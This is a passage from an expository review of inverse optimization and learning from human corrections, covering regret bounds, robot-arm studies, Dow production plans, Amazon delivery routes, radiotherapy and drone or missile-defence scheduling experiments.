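Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no method can beat the 1/√N rate in general, but their example introduces a new feature in every mission. Planning software usually has a short, fixed list of features, which makes much stronger guarantees possible. Research on these guarantees is called *online inverse optimization*. It studies the same exchange of proposal and response, usually assuming that the planner responds with the best plan available.

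The total regret of the first methods grew with √N. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gave an efficient method whose total regret grows only as d ln N, where d is the number of weights. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) reached the same rate with less computation. Like the simple update, Sakaue's method adds up the differences between proposals and responses, but it moves the weights less in directions where earlier edits have already moved them a lot.

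In September and October 2026 three papers removed the dependence on N for arbitrary sets of plans while keeping the bound modest in d. With features and weights scaled to length at most 1, the limits for five weights are:

- about 104 in Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, whose limit is proportional to d. An AI system called Cogentic found the main result with no human input after the initial prompt.
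- about 4.7 million in Sakaue (2026), *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. The limit grows only as √d, the best possible rate, but the constant is enormous and the method has no known guarantee of running quickly.
- about 28.5 in Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, which achieves the √d rate with a fast method.

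Cai and colleagues record the directions that past corrections have covered, and take longer steps in new directions than in familiar ones. They never delete entries from this record, so they have to give each one less influence. Gupta and colleagues delete an entry once the estimated weights have moved far enough from their values when the entry was made. This lets them give each new entry more influence, which reduces the limit from order d to order √d.

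A limit of 28.5 on total regret equals about 14 missions with the worst possible regret, however many years the software stays in use. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. The software could propose good plans for a thousand missions and then do badly in the first week of an operation with unfamiliar trade-offs. It could also keep making ever smaller mistakes indefinitely. And the guarantee assumes fixed weights, so the count in effect starts again if a commander changes priorities.

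Low regret, like the earlier guarantees about predictions, doesn't mean that the software has found the planner's weights, as Cai and colleagues point out. These theorems are therefore of little use to a commander who wants to inspect r as well as receive good plans.

The results extend to imperfect planners, but regret is then measured against the planner's response rather than the best plan. Cai and colleagues require only that each response be at least as good as the proposal. When the planner changes P to T, this adds 3 units of regret, even though Q was 17.5 better than P. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) also allows edits that make the plan worse. If D is the total amount by which the planner's responses fall short of the best plans, regret against those responses is at most of order √d + d<sup>1/4</sup>√D.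 For weights that are never negative and add up to 1, which suits most planning objectives, √d improves to roughly ln d. Regret against the best plans is larger by D, so it grows without limit if the planner falls a little short in every mission.

Some planning problems allow stronger guarantees. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) study M-convex sets, such as the set of all ways to choose 5 sites out of 20. With C corrupted responses, their method's total regret is of order (C + 1) d ln d, and the method doesn't require knowing C in advance.

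### Which feature the edit was about

The simple update treats every change in the plan as deliberate. Suppose V also leaves the target area unwatched for 4 minutes, while U leaves no gap. With η = 0.025, the update lowers the weight on unwatched minutes by 0.1. This is justified if the planner knowingly accepted the gap in exchange for the other changes, but the planner may never have noticed it.

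Losey and colleagues had the same problem with robot arms. A person who pushes the arm down towards the table often tilts the cup it is holding by accident. They assume that each correction is meant to change one feature, so they put all features on a common scale and update only the weight of the one that changed most.

The researchers tested the one-at-a-time rule with 12 people, who corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup. In one task only the weight on the cup's height was wrong, and in the other all the weights were wrong. Everyone did both tasks with both versions of the update. When all the weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought the learned weights closer to the right ones. When only one was wrong, the results were mixed: the cup's angle was better but its height was worse. The one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. Participants saw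 the desired movement beforehand, so the experiment tested how well people could convey a known objective. Planners, by contrast, may have to work out their priorities while they edit.

The rule also fits vehicle assignments less well than robot arms. A person correcting a robot arm can often lower a cup without tilting it, but a planner can rarely cut exposure without adding flight time. In Mission 3, flight time changed by 20 minutes and exposure by 10, so without rescaling the rule would select flight time, although the planner probably wanted less exposure and accepted the extra flight time. With two features the choice hardly matters, because lowering one weight and raising the other both increase r. With more features, selecting flight time would change its weight relative to all the others. For plans, it might be better to select the feature that improved most.

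It may be simpler to ask planners why they changed a plan. In *Coactive Critiquing* (2016), users can add a critique to an edit, and the software uses critiques to add features it lacked. For example, a planner might move a route and note that it was "too close to the village". If the software has no feature for distance from the village, updating its existing weights can't capture that reason.

### When the planner accepts the proposal

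If the planner accepts a proposal, the difference in the update is zero, so the weights stay the same. Regret measured against the planner's response is also zero, so the software would show no regret with a planner who approves every proposal without reading it.

A planner may accept a proposed plan because they checked it and agreed, because they had no time to change it before take-off, or because they assumed the computer knew better. Algorithms that learn from supervision often treat a lack of intervention as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people intervene reliably enough to justify this assumption.

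Sixty participants each watched a robot arm place 64 shapes and could push it towards the hole of the matching colour. For half the participants, the arm was heading for the right hole in 75% of trials, and for the other half in 25%. The researchers also varied how easily people could tell from the movement where the arm was going, which made six groups of ten. The robot followed fixed paths and everyone received the maximum pay, but participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would raise their pay.

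| | Robot right in 25% of trials | Robot right in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People missed four times as many of the poor robot's errors as of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the competent robot too much. When the arm's movements were efficient or easy to read, people also stepped in earlier with the competent robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

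The chance that an uncorrected trial was a failure depends on both how often the robot fails and how often people miss a failure. Over 64 trials, the rates in the table imply that failures made up about a quarter of the movements people left uncorrected with the poor robot, and about 1% with the good one. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, and advise designers to be more doubtful of silence when the robot is competent. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their other results, so the advice needs more support. The missed failures still show that silence isn't the same as approval.

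The problem is probably worse in mission planning than in the experiment. Participants had nothing else to do, and a red shape above a blue hole is plainly wrong. A plan with a slightly poor trade-off between flight time and exposure looks much like a good one, and a busy planner may have little reason to look for the difference.

The timing of a correction can help in interpreting it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) tested three uses of timing. Timing helped to identify which features of a robot's movement prompt people to step in, and to infer quickly where a person wants the robot to go, but it did not help to learn more precise constraints on the task.

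*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) separated the evidence before a correction from the evidence after it. It used 876 corrections of a robot arm, which it reports came from 120 people, although the 2025 study it cites as the source reports 60. One model assumed that the robot's movement looked worse and worse to the person until they stepped in. Another assumed only that the corrected movement was better than the one it replaced. In the runs used to choose settings, the first model predicted the time of the next correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the second. The second was better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go. A combination of the two did well at both, including for people whose data was not used in training. Nobody has yet used the learned values to control a robot,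 so whether they would reduce the need for corrections is unknown.

This method doesn't transfer directly to a plan on a screen, because the plan doesn't move towards a mistake. The closest equivalent would be a log of how long the planner looked at each proposal and which parts they opened. An approval after four minutes of checking routes should get more weight than one after four seconds.

### How proposals shape the corrections

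Edits tend to stay close to the proposal because large changes take effort. In Losey and colleagues' model, a person balances a better movement against the effort of moving the arm away from its path, but the effort term drops out of the approximation used to derive the update. The software then learns from the direction and size of the edit without considering that the person may have stopped to avoid more work. Two planners with the same weights can therefore lead the software to learn different values of r if they receive different proposals or if one is more tired.

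Proposals also determine which errors the planner's corrections can reveal. Suppose the software uses r = 2.5 and the planner's true rate is 2.1. Their choices differ only when avoiding a minute of exposure adds between 2.1 and 2.5 minutes of flight. If no mission involves such a trade-off, the planner has nothing to correct and the error remains.

If such a mission does come up, counting acceptances as choices can make the estimate of r worse. Suppose the software proposes 24 extra minutes of flight to avoid 10 minutes of exposure, and the planner would prefer not to make the detour but accepts it because of a lack of time. An analyst who later records this plan as the planner's choice will conclude that r is at least 2.4, which excludes the true value, because the plan reflects the software's estimate of r and not the planner's preference.

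Ignoring acceptances avoids this loop but allows another. A map that shades the reach of each air-defence system makes exposure easy to see, but twenty wasted minutes of flight are hard to notice. A planner who edits only what stands out will repeatedly cut exposure and never shorten a flight. Each of these edits raises the weight on exposure, and no edit lowers it. The proposals become more cautious until the routes are so long that somebody notices, or until drones run short of endurance for other tasks. To detect the problem earlier, the staff could occasionally ask the planner to choose between two plans without marking which one the software prefers.

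## What studies of working planners found

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs, simulations and laboratory tasks. Researchers have also applied inverse optimization to plans that people made at work for a chemical plant, delivery routes and radiation treatment. Like a drone planner, these people had to choose among many feasible plans, with competing goals and no written objective.

### Production plans at Dow

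Dixit and colleagues published their study of planners at Dow in August 2026. As far as they know, it was the first to use data-driven inverse optimization on real production plans to measure what planners care about. The plant they studied makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order. A *campaign* is a run of one product, and a *cycle* is a full round of eight campaigns. The planners decide how long each campaign lasts.

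The researchers had 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. They fitted the weights to 50 plans and tested the predictions on the other 20, using five random splits in total. Several planners had made the plans, but the researchers treated them as one decision-maker with one objective. The plans also show what the planners intended more than what happened, because the planners revise them regularly and the plant carries out only the first few periods of each.

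An interview with a planner helped the researchers draw up seven candidate objectives:

- the cost of holding inventory
- stock below the desired range at the start of a campaign
- stock above the desired range at the start of a campaign
- stock below the desired range at the end of a campaign
- stock above the desired range at the end of a campaign
- cycles outside the desired length
- gaps in production

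They left out some objectives specific to Dow's business for confidentiality, and rescaled the seven so that their weights could be compared.

A model that minimised only holding cost predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. Holding cost was the only objective with a known price, so a modeller with no other information would probably start with it. Adding the four stock-range objectives improved the predictions, and adding the last two improved them further. In the full model, the weight on holding cost was zero. The weights on shortages were far higher than those on excess stock, and the weights on irregular cycles and production gaps were also fairly high.

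Holding cost can get a weight of zero even when inventory costs money. The planners control stock by keeping it within a range, so the range objectives may already explain most of what holding cost would add, much as flight minutes and battery use overlapped in the earlier example. The fitting method also included a penalty that favours models with few nonzero weights, which can push a weight to zero when other objectives explain the same choices.

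### Asking an expert about the weights

Dixit and colleagues turned their results into eleven statements and discussed them with an expert planner:

| Statement | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Planners don't consider holding cost directly | True |
| 2. Avoiding shortages matters more than avoiding excess stock | True |
| 3. Stock at the end of a campaign matters more than stock at the start | False |
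| 4. Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
| 5. Planners strongly want to reduce downtime | True |
| 6. Planners balance downtime against stock levels | False |
| 7. Planners care less about the later part of a plan | True |
| 8. Avoiding low stock matters more in early periods | True |
| 9. Consistent cycle lengths matter more in later periods | True |
| 10. Stock at the start of a campaign matters more than stock at the end | True |
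| 11. Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

Statement 3 was based on the weights on shortages, which were higher for the end of a campaign than for the start. The expert said that planners look at both, and that the start should matter more if anything, because later revisions can still change how a campaign ends. The models with five and seven objectives had both weighted the end more heavily, so a result can be consistent across models and still be wrong.

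The ranking changed when the researchers let the weights vary over time. Predictions had got worse in later periods, so they divided each plan into four blocks of 50 periods and fitted separate weights to each. Shortages at the start of a campaign now had the higher weight, especially in the early blocks. That weight fell over time, while the weight on consistent cycles rose. The expert explained that planners will stretch a cycle to fill actual orders, which fall in the early periods. Later periods contain mostly forecasts, and planners keep cycles regular there to prepare for forecasts that turn out wrong.

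A single weight had to cover both near-term orders and distant forecasts, which probably hid the difference. A drone planner might likewise use one exchange rate for flights in the next hour and another for tomorrow's provisional flights. A single value of r fitted to both groups would not describe either very well.

Statement 6 was wrong for a different reason. The weight on production gaps was lower than the weights on shortages, which suggested that planners sometimes accept idle time to keep stock within range. The expert said idling the plant very rarely has a significant benefit, so planners don't normally consider it. But some of the recorded plans contained short gaps, and nobody knew why. A very high weight on gaps would have made those plans look like serious mistakes, so fitting the weights to them produced a lower one.

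If something outside the model caused the gaps, the planners may not have had a choice, as when a standing order ruled out plan P in Mission 1. The researchers could have excluded the forced gaps if they had recorded why each gap occurred.

The expert's confirmation of nine out of eleven statements is weaker evidence than it may seem. Statement 10 is the reverse of statement 3, so one explanation from the expert settled both. Several others, such as those about avoiding shortages and keeping the plant running, would be true of many factories. The expert was also responding to statements the researchers had already written, and agreeing with those is easier than ranking the objectives without seeing the results. Dixit and colleagues don't say whether the expert was the planner who had helped list the objectives.

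An expert can confirm the direction of a priority, but probably not the size of its weight. Someone may be sure that shortages are worse than excess stock without knowing whether they are five or fifty times worse. One expert also can't show that the other planners shared the same priorities. The interview was most useful where the expert disagreed and gave a reason, because this exposed a problem with the model or the data.

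The last version of the model let the weights vary by product as well as by time. With seven objectives, four blocks and eight products, it could have up to 224 weights, fitted to 50 plans. It predicted stocks more accurately overall, but training took nearly 17 hours, compared with about 50 minutes for the seven-weight model. The expert agreed that planners favour some products, but the researchers never learned whether those were the products with high weights. They note that a high weight on shortages could also mean that the demand forecasts for a product are regularly too low. Planners would then keep extra stock to make up for the low forecasts, even if the product was no more important than others.

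### Learning unwritten rules

A weighted sum can also go wrong when planners follow a rule that isn't in the model. In an August 2026 paper that shares three authors with the Dow study, Holani and colleagues estimate weights and rules together. The analyst lists candidate rules, such as "each facility makes at most five products", and gives each an unknown reward that lowers the cost of any plan that follows the rule. Each reward is another weight, so the cutting-plane algorithm can estimate it along with the others. Planners can still break a rule in this model if they gain enough elsewhere.

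Holani and colleagues first tested their method on a synthetic shift-assignment problem with five workers and ten time periods. The simulated planner wanted to keep labour costs down and preferred to staff some periods more than others. One worker didn't want to work from period 6 onwards, and the planner respected this only when demand was low. The method broadly recovered the planner's preferences, including their dependence on demand. Under the learned weights, the planner's schedules were suboptimal by only 0.11% on average, but the predicted assignments differed from the actual ones by 5.54%, so different schedules can score almost the same under the learned weights. Holani and colleagues did not report results without rules for this problem, so the gain from including them is unknown.

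The second test, also synthetic, shows the effect of a missing rule more clearly. A simulated planner assigned 15 products to three facilities, maximising total return and making no more than five products at any facility. The analyst considered three possible goals: total return, return per unit and production volume. Given 500 training examples and a list of possible product limits, the method gave total return a weight of 48.8 and the other two goals a weight of 1 each. It also gave large rewards to the five-product rule at all three facilities, and the relative prediction error was below 0.005.

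Without the rules, inverse optimization gave all three goals a weight of 1. An analyst would have concluded that the planner cared about them equally, when the planner cared only about total return and had a limit on complexity. Prediction errors were also much larger when the limit was strict. If a drone planner had an unwritten rule, such as never sending two drones through the same valley, the weights learned from that planner's choices could be similarly misleading.

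The method can find a rule only if the analyst has thought to list it. The list in this test included the correct rule, so the test doesn't show what happens when the list contains a similar rule instead.

### Delivery drivers and computed routes

The largest set of real decisions comes from a competition that Amazon ran in 2021 with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Competitors received 6,112 routes for training and had to predict the order of stops on the other 3,072.

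Drivers often depart from the routes that Amazon's software plans, according to Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), who work at Amazon. Van Beek (2022), in *Learning Drivers' Preferences in Delivery Route Planning*, attributes this to drivers' knowledge of things that are hard to model, such as where to park and which streets are slow or winding. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, found that 1,107 high-quality driver routes took on average 12.9% more travel time than the fastest possible routes.

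Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, applied inverse optimization to these data. Individual stops were of little use because Amazon had altered their coordinates to protect customers' privacy, and few stops appeared on more than one route. But every stop belonged to one of Amazon's planning zones, and drivers usually finished one zone before moving to the next. The researchers therefore learned a cost for travelling between each pair of zones, in four steps:

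1. Convert each driver's route from a sequence of stops into a sequence of zones.
2. Start with the straight-line distances between zones as costs, and adjust them to make the drivers' sequences close to optimal.
3. For a new route, find the cheapest order of zones under the learned costs.
4. Find a fast route through the stops that follows this order.

The competition's score measures how far a predicted route is from the driver's route, and zero is an exact match. A general version of the method scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th among the 48 models that qualified for the final round. A version adapted to the routing problem scored 0.0302, which would have placed second. With only a fifth of the training routes, the adapted version still scored 0.0334.

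Much of the improvement probably came from patterns the researchers added by hand. Amazon's zone codes have a form like P-12.3C, and drivers tended to visit zones with similar codes together. The adapted method penalised routes that left a group of related zones or jumped between distant codes. These penalties were much larger than the initial distances, so the learned weights mattered mainly where the patterns allowed more than one order of zones. The researchers also changed the training algorithm, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of the patterns.

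Holani and colleagues used the same routes for their third test, but learned how strongly to reward each pattern. They compared possible ways of grouping the zone codes and selected two levels of groups, the same two that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues had added by hand. A third level made the predictions slightly worse. Their scores separate the effect of the rules from that of the learned costs:

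| | No rules | Two grouping rules |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distances | 0.0633 | 0.0573 |
| Learned costs between zones | 0.0571 | 0.0533 |

Adding two rules helped about as much as learning a separate cost for every pair of zones, and using both worked best. Adding the rules to the learned costs reduced the score by about 7%. The rules also brought the number of times predicted routes crossed between the larger groups of zones from at least 24% above the drivers' number to within about 4% of it.

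However, 0.0533 is almost the same as the 0.0535 that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues got from their general version without rules. The gain from learning rules (0.0038) is about the same size as the difference between the two implementations without rules (0.0036). The much better score of 0.0302 may be partly due to the penalty on jumps between distant codes, which Holani and colleagues did not include. The competition's winners, Cook and colleagues, relied on constraints they found in past routes and did not use inverse optimization.

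Even the adapted method put about 32% of zones in the wrong position in the sequence. The score could still be low because the misplaced zones were generally close to the right ones.

It is also unclear how far these patterns reflect the drivers' own preferences. Amazon designed the zones, and drivers start from routes that Amazon proposes. Cook and colleagues add that warehouse sorting and van loading can restrict the order of deliveries. A driver may finish a zone before leaving it because its parcels are at the front of the van. The learned costs would still predict the route, but they would be a poor guide if the warehouse changed its loading process.

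Costs for pairs of zones are also harder to reuse than an exchange rate. When a new route included a zone missing from the training data, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues had to use straight-line distance for it. If drones were sent to a new area, the same problem would arise for every zone, whereas planners could at least try a value of r there.

### Radiation treatment plans

Researchers applied inverse optimization to radiotherapy before these factory and delivery studies. A treatment plan must deliver enough radiation to a tumour while limiting the dose to healthy tissue. Dixit and colleagues cite work that inferred how clinicians weigh these goals. Today the weights can also come from a predicted dose rather than directly from one clinician's plan. Software predicts a suitable radiation distribution for a new patient from past cases, then looks for a plan close to it. *OpenKBP-Opt*,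 an evaluation of 76 planning systems, connects this approach to weighted objectives through the dual variables of the planning problem.

In *Gamma knife knowledge-based planning with isocenter selection*, Zhang, Ruschin and Chan (2026) tested a recent version of the method on 20 patients with brain tumours. The Gamma Knife focuses many radiation beams on chosen points called isocentres. A neural network predicted the dose from a brain scan, and inverse optimization estimated the five objective weights that made this dose as close to optimal as possible. The weights were for too little dose in the target, too much dose in the target, spillover just outside it, how quickly the dose fell off, and treatment time. The planning software then used them to choose the isocentres and how long each beam stayed on.

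The main measure was conformity, which is higher when the treated region matches the target more closely. With the same limit on isocentres as the clinical plans, the new plans scored 0.657 on average, compared with 0.662 for the clinical plans. When Zhang and colleagues allowed different limits and chose the best plan for each patient, the average rose to 0.717. Those plans usually had more isocentres and took longer to deliver (27.2 minutes compared with 24.4). The gain therefore seems to come mainly from the extra isocentres, and it doesn't show that the learned weights were better than the clinicians' judgment.

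### Predicting plans, recovering weights and improving results

A method can predict a planner's next plan without recovering the planner's weights, and it can do both without improving the plans, so each of these goals needs its own test.

In the Dow and Amazon studies, researchers tested predictions on plans they had kept out of training. To test directly whether a model recovers a planner's weights, researchers need to know the true weights, and in these studies they knew them only for simulated planners. Good predictions aren't enough to show that the weights are right. The Dow model with seven weights predicted stocks better than the simpler models, but the expert rejected two of the conclusions that the researchers drew from its weights.

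To test whether results improve, researchers need a measure other than similarity to past plans. Merchán and colleagues explain that Amazon rated past routes on driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, and that all the test routes had a high rating. But the competition scored new routes only on how closely they matched the drivers' routes. A new route that was easier to drive and pleased more customers would still lose points for being different.

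*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) makes the related criticism that matching drivers' preferences doesn't necessarily minimise the cost of a route. In Cook and colleagues' comparison, the drivers' routes took about 23 minutes longer than the fastest ones. The extra time may have saved effort on parking and carrying parcels, or some of it may have been unnecessary, but the similarity score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

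Kitaoka's outperformance method aims directly for improvement. In the two experiments with real citations, each feature measured how thoroughly a selection of papers covered a particular word. With the simplest algorithm, the method fell short of researchers' actual selections by less than the standard loss did in 92 of 100 runs on one dataset and 81 of 100 on the other. This is progress on the measured features, but a selection that covers more words may not be more useful to the researcher.

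## What studies of drone teams and military tasks found

The data from Dow's planners and Amazon's drivers came from real work. The closest comparable military data come from games, laboratory missions and computer-generated examples. Several of the methods in the military studies also learn something other than a set of weights.

### Learning from players of a missile-defence game

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, studied how people use decoys to protect a ship from anti-ship missiles. Missiles follow different cues, such as heat or radar reflections, so each needs the right decoy in the right place. Some decoys, such as drones, last the whole engagement, while flares burn out. A decoy that distracts one missile can send another into the ship.

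The data came from a training game called Strike Group Defender. Players gained 10,000 points for each missile they neutralised, and lost 5,000 for each hit on the ship and 25 to 1,000 for each decoy they used. The researchers collected 311 games by 35 people at a federally funded research centre. The players' expertise ranged from general knowledge of the problem to professional experience. The researchers concentrated on 16 attack scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile. These scenarios accounted for 162 games by 27 people.

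The method, *apprenticeship scheduling*, turns each decision into a set of comparisons. Suppose a player could have taken action a, b or c and took a. The software subtracts the features of b from those of a and labels the result as a preferred difference. It labels the reverse difference as not preferred, then does the same for a and c. It doesn't compare b and c, because the player's choice doesn't show which was better. A decision tree learns from many such examples to predict which of two actions an expert would prefer. In a new situation, the software compares every available action with every other and picks the one that wins the most comparisons. In the general method, a second classifier decides whether to take that action or wait.

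These comparisons look like the inequalities in inverse optimization, but they produce a *policy* (a rule for choosing the next action) rather than weights. The tree doesn't contain the number of points' worth of decoys a player would use to prevent one hit. As with behaviour cloning, the software would need new examples if each decoy took ten times as many points.

The researchers tested the policy by training it on 15 winning games and having it play the scenario they had left out, repeating this for all 16 scenarios. It averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the human players, and beat the players' average in 12 scenarios. Gombolay and colleagues report a p-value below 0.011, but that matches the chance of winning 13 or more of the 16 scenarios by luck. The chance of winning 12 or more is 0.038, which is still below their 5% threshold.

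The players' average appears to include games that went badly, whereas the policy learned only from games in which the player had stopped every missile. Part of the policy's lead over the players may therefore come from the choice of examples rather than from smoothing out human errors, as in Bowman's theory. The game also had an agreed score for identifying good examples, but a file of drone assignments has no such score.

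The policy remained accurate despite random mistakes in the schedules it learned from. When a simulated scheduler chose the wrong task 20% of the time, 15 schedules were enough for the policy to average at least 90% accuracy, both at choosing the right task and at recognising when to schedule nothing.

The researchers also used the policy to speed up an ordinary optimiser. The policy proposes a first schedule, and the optimiser can then skip any part of the search that can't improve on it. With a policy trained on 10-missile scenarios, the optimiser found the best schedule 4.6 times as fast for 10 missiles, 7.9 times as fast for 15 and 9.5 times as fast for 20. The researchers wrote the objective themselves and used the players' decisions only to speed up the search. A staff that already trusts its weights could use old plans in the same way.

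A second test used a simulated hospital labour ward. Seven nurses who normally manage such a ward made more than 3,000 decisions in the simulation, and the software then advised 15 other nurses on where to put new patients and who should look after them. The nurses accepted 114 of the 129 recommendations that the policy ranked highest, and rejected 112 of the 127 that it ranked lowest. The test was fairly easy, because some of the low-ranked recommendations were impossible to carry out and none was nearly as good as the alternative.

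The researchers didn't know that only one room had cardiac monitors, so some of the rejected advice suggested a less suitable room for patients with heart problems. The nurses pointed this out. A drone planner's file could lack a feature like this for years if nobody talks to the planner.

Gombolay and colleagues also describe PTIME, an older assistant that did use an explicit objective. It asked office workers in detail how they liked to schedule meetings, turned their answers into an objective function and solved an optimisation problem for each new meeting. Users accepted 60% of its suggestions after it had been in development for about ten years.

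### When people set the weights themselves

Planners can also set the weights themselves during the mission, instead of having them inferred. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reported an experiment with 30 students and researchers, only one of whom had served in the military. Each person supervised three drones, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat in a simulated search for ten hidden targets.

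The planning software's objective could include five things: area covered, search tasks the person had created, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel saved. One group of ten people worked with a fixed objective. A second group could choose one of the five as the top priority, and a third could choose any combination. Selected items had a weight of 1 and unselected items 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected.

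Everyone flew two 20-minute missions. In one the rules of engagement stayed the same, and in the other they changed every five minutes:

| Minutes | Main instruction | Lower priorities | Destroying hostile targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible | Tracking | Forbidden |
| 5–10 | Search the two southern quadrants | Tracking | Forbidden |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely | Saving fuel, then destroying targets | Third priority |
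| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets | | High priority |

The three groups did about equally well overall at searching, tracking and destroying targets. People who could choose only one priority found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the rules had a single main goal. People who could tick several priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest and answered questions about the state of the mission more accurately than the other groups.

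The researchers did not try to infer weights from this behaviour, but the experiment shows why that would be hard. For the first ten minutes of the changing mission, the rules forbade destroying hostile targets. An analyst who didn't know the rules would conclude that people cared little about destroying them, and the opposite from the last five minutes. Fitting one set of weights to all 20 minutes would produce a mixture of priorities that nobody had ordered. If the analyst enters the ban as a constraint, the first ten minutes provide no information about the weight on destroying targets, just as a forced choice of plan Q provides none about r. Records of old missions are therefore much more useful if they include the orders in force when each plan was made.

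The settings people chose are also an unreliable record of their priorities. Participants could not enter the third period's ranking on either screen, because one allowed a single priority and the other gave all selected priorities equal weight. People limited to one priority changed it 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for those who could select several. Clare and colleagues suggest that the people limited to one priority had to keep trying different settings to get an acceptable plan. One participant who could select several wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." A weight that someone chose to trick the software is weak evidence of what that person wanted. The plan they finally accepted and the proposals they turned down would probably be better evidence.

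Three people destroyed a hostile target when the rules forbade it, and all three were in the group with a single priority. The researchers couldn't tell whether inexperience, poor training or the screen design was the cause. The groups were also small, and three offenders scattered at random among 30 people would all land in the same group about 9% of the time. Whatever the cause, inverse optimization would count these attacks as evidence that the planner valued destroying targets, unless someone marked them as violations.

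Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and co-authors, in which six people had up to 15 minutes to plan each drone mission in advance. The targets had known values and risks. Some versions of the software let participants adjust the weights on five factors: target value, risk, missiles used, distance and mission time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time.

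The best plans on those two goals alone came from a version in which participants couldn't change the objective. In discussions afterwards, participants confirmed that they had set their own risk tolerances and considered more than value and time. They still gave their highest rating to the version with the most control over the weights.

The same thing could easily happen in Mission 1. A planner whose only instruction is to keep flights short should choose plan P. If the planner dislikes risk and chooses Q, inverse optimization will estimate r to be at least 4/3. That correctly describes how the planner chose, but the instruction implied an r of 0. The result doesn't show whether the planner was wrong to consider risk, since the instruction's author may have taken caution for granted and left it out. With only six participants, the experiment also can't show how common such additions are.

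### Adjusting a robot team to a supervisor's suggestion

Two papers apply inverse optimization to teams of robots. Both assume that a supervisor watches the team and occasionally suggests a different assignment. As in Ahuja and Orlin's method, the software looks for the smallest change to its current parameters that would have produced the suggested assignment. The argument for small changes is that the current parameters already reflect a good deal of expertise and past data, which a few suggestions shouldn't erase.

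Shi and Sukhatme (2024), in *Inverse Risk-sensitive Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, infer how a supervisor perceives risk. Their robots capture targets that may damage them. The forward problem is to maximise the total reward while keeping the chance that every assigned robot stays intact above a threshold δ. A supervisor may not take the software's probabilities at face value, so the method replaces each probability p with a perceived one:

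w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)<sup>α</sup>).

When α and β are both 1, the perceived probability equals p. Other values bend the curve, and economists use such curves to describe how people misjudge probabilities. The method estimates α, β and δ but not the rewards, so it learns how a person views risk, not the weights of an objective.

In an example with ten robots and four targets, the software starts with α = 1, β = 1 and δ = 0.8. A bolder suggestion changes these to α = 0.49, β = 0.36 and δ = 0.75, and the resulting curve weights a 50% chance of avoiding damage as if it were 74%. A more cautious suggestion gives α = 0.75, β = 1.0 and δ = 0.8, and a 90% chance is then weighted as if it were 83%.

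The suggested values of β and δ can't show whether the supervisor thinks the robots are safer or is willing to accept more damage. The software assigns robots one at a time, always taking the pair with the highest reward relative to its risk. β multiplies every risk equally, so it doesn't affect that order. It matters only in the limit on total risk, where lowering β has the same effect as lowering δ. The bolder values of β = 0.36 and δ = 0.75 therefore give the same assignments as β = 1 and δ = 0.45. The preference for small changes determines how the adjustment is split between β and δ, much as a convention had to divide the weight between flight minutes and battery use.

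Shi and Sukhatme imagine a supervisor who becomes bolder after a few rounds without damage. That may be reasonable if the software underestimated the robots, but a short run of good results is weak evidence. A team with an 80% chance of avoiding damage in each round will get through three rounds undamaged about half the time. The method would adjust the parameters to match the supervisor's new confidence whether or not it is justified.

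Shi, Liu and colleagues do learn weights in the second paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization*, which expands on a 2024 conference paper. They consider robots that collect measurements or watch for events. The robots' objectives are *submodular*, meaning they have diminishing returns, so a second drone over the same valley adds less than the first. The total score is a weighted sum of several such objectives. Finding the best set of paths is hard, so the software picks one path at a time, always the one that adds most to the total.

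If the supervisor suggests a set of paths, each step of this procedure gives inequalities requiring the suggested path to add at least as much as every other path available at that step. These inequalities are linear in the weights, so finding the nearest weights that satisfy them is easy once the order of the steps is known. But supervisors don't give an order, and eight paths can be ordered in 40,320 ways. The software builds up an order one path at a time and abandons an order as soon as it would need a larger change in the weights than the best complete order found so far.

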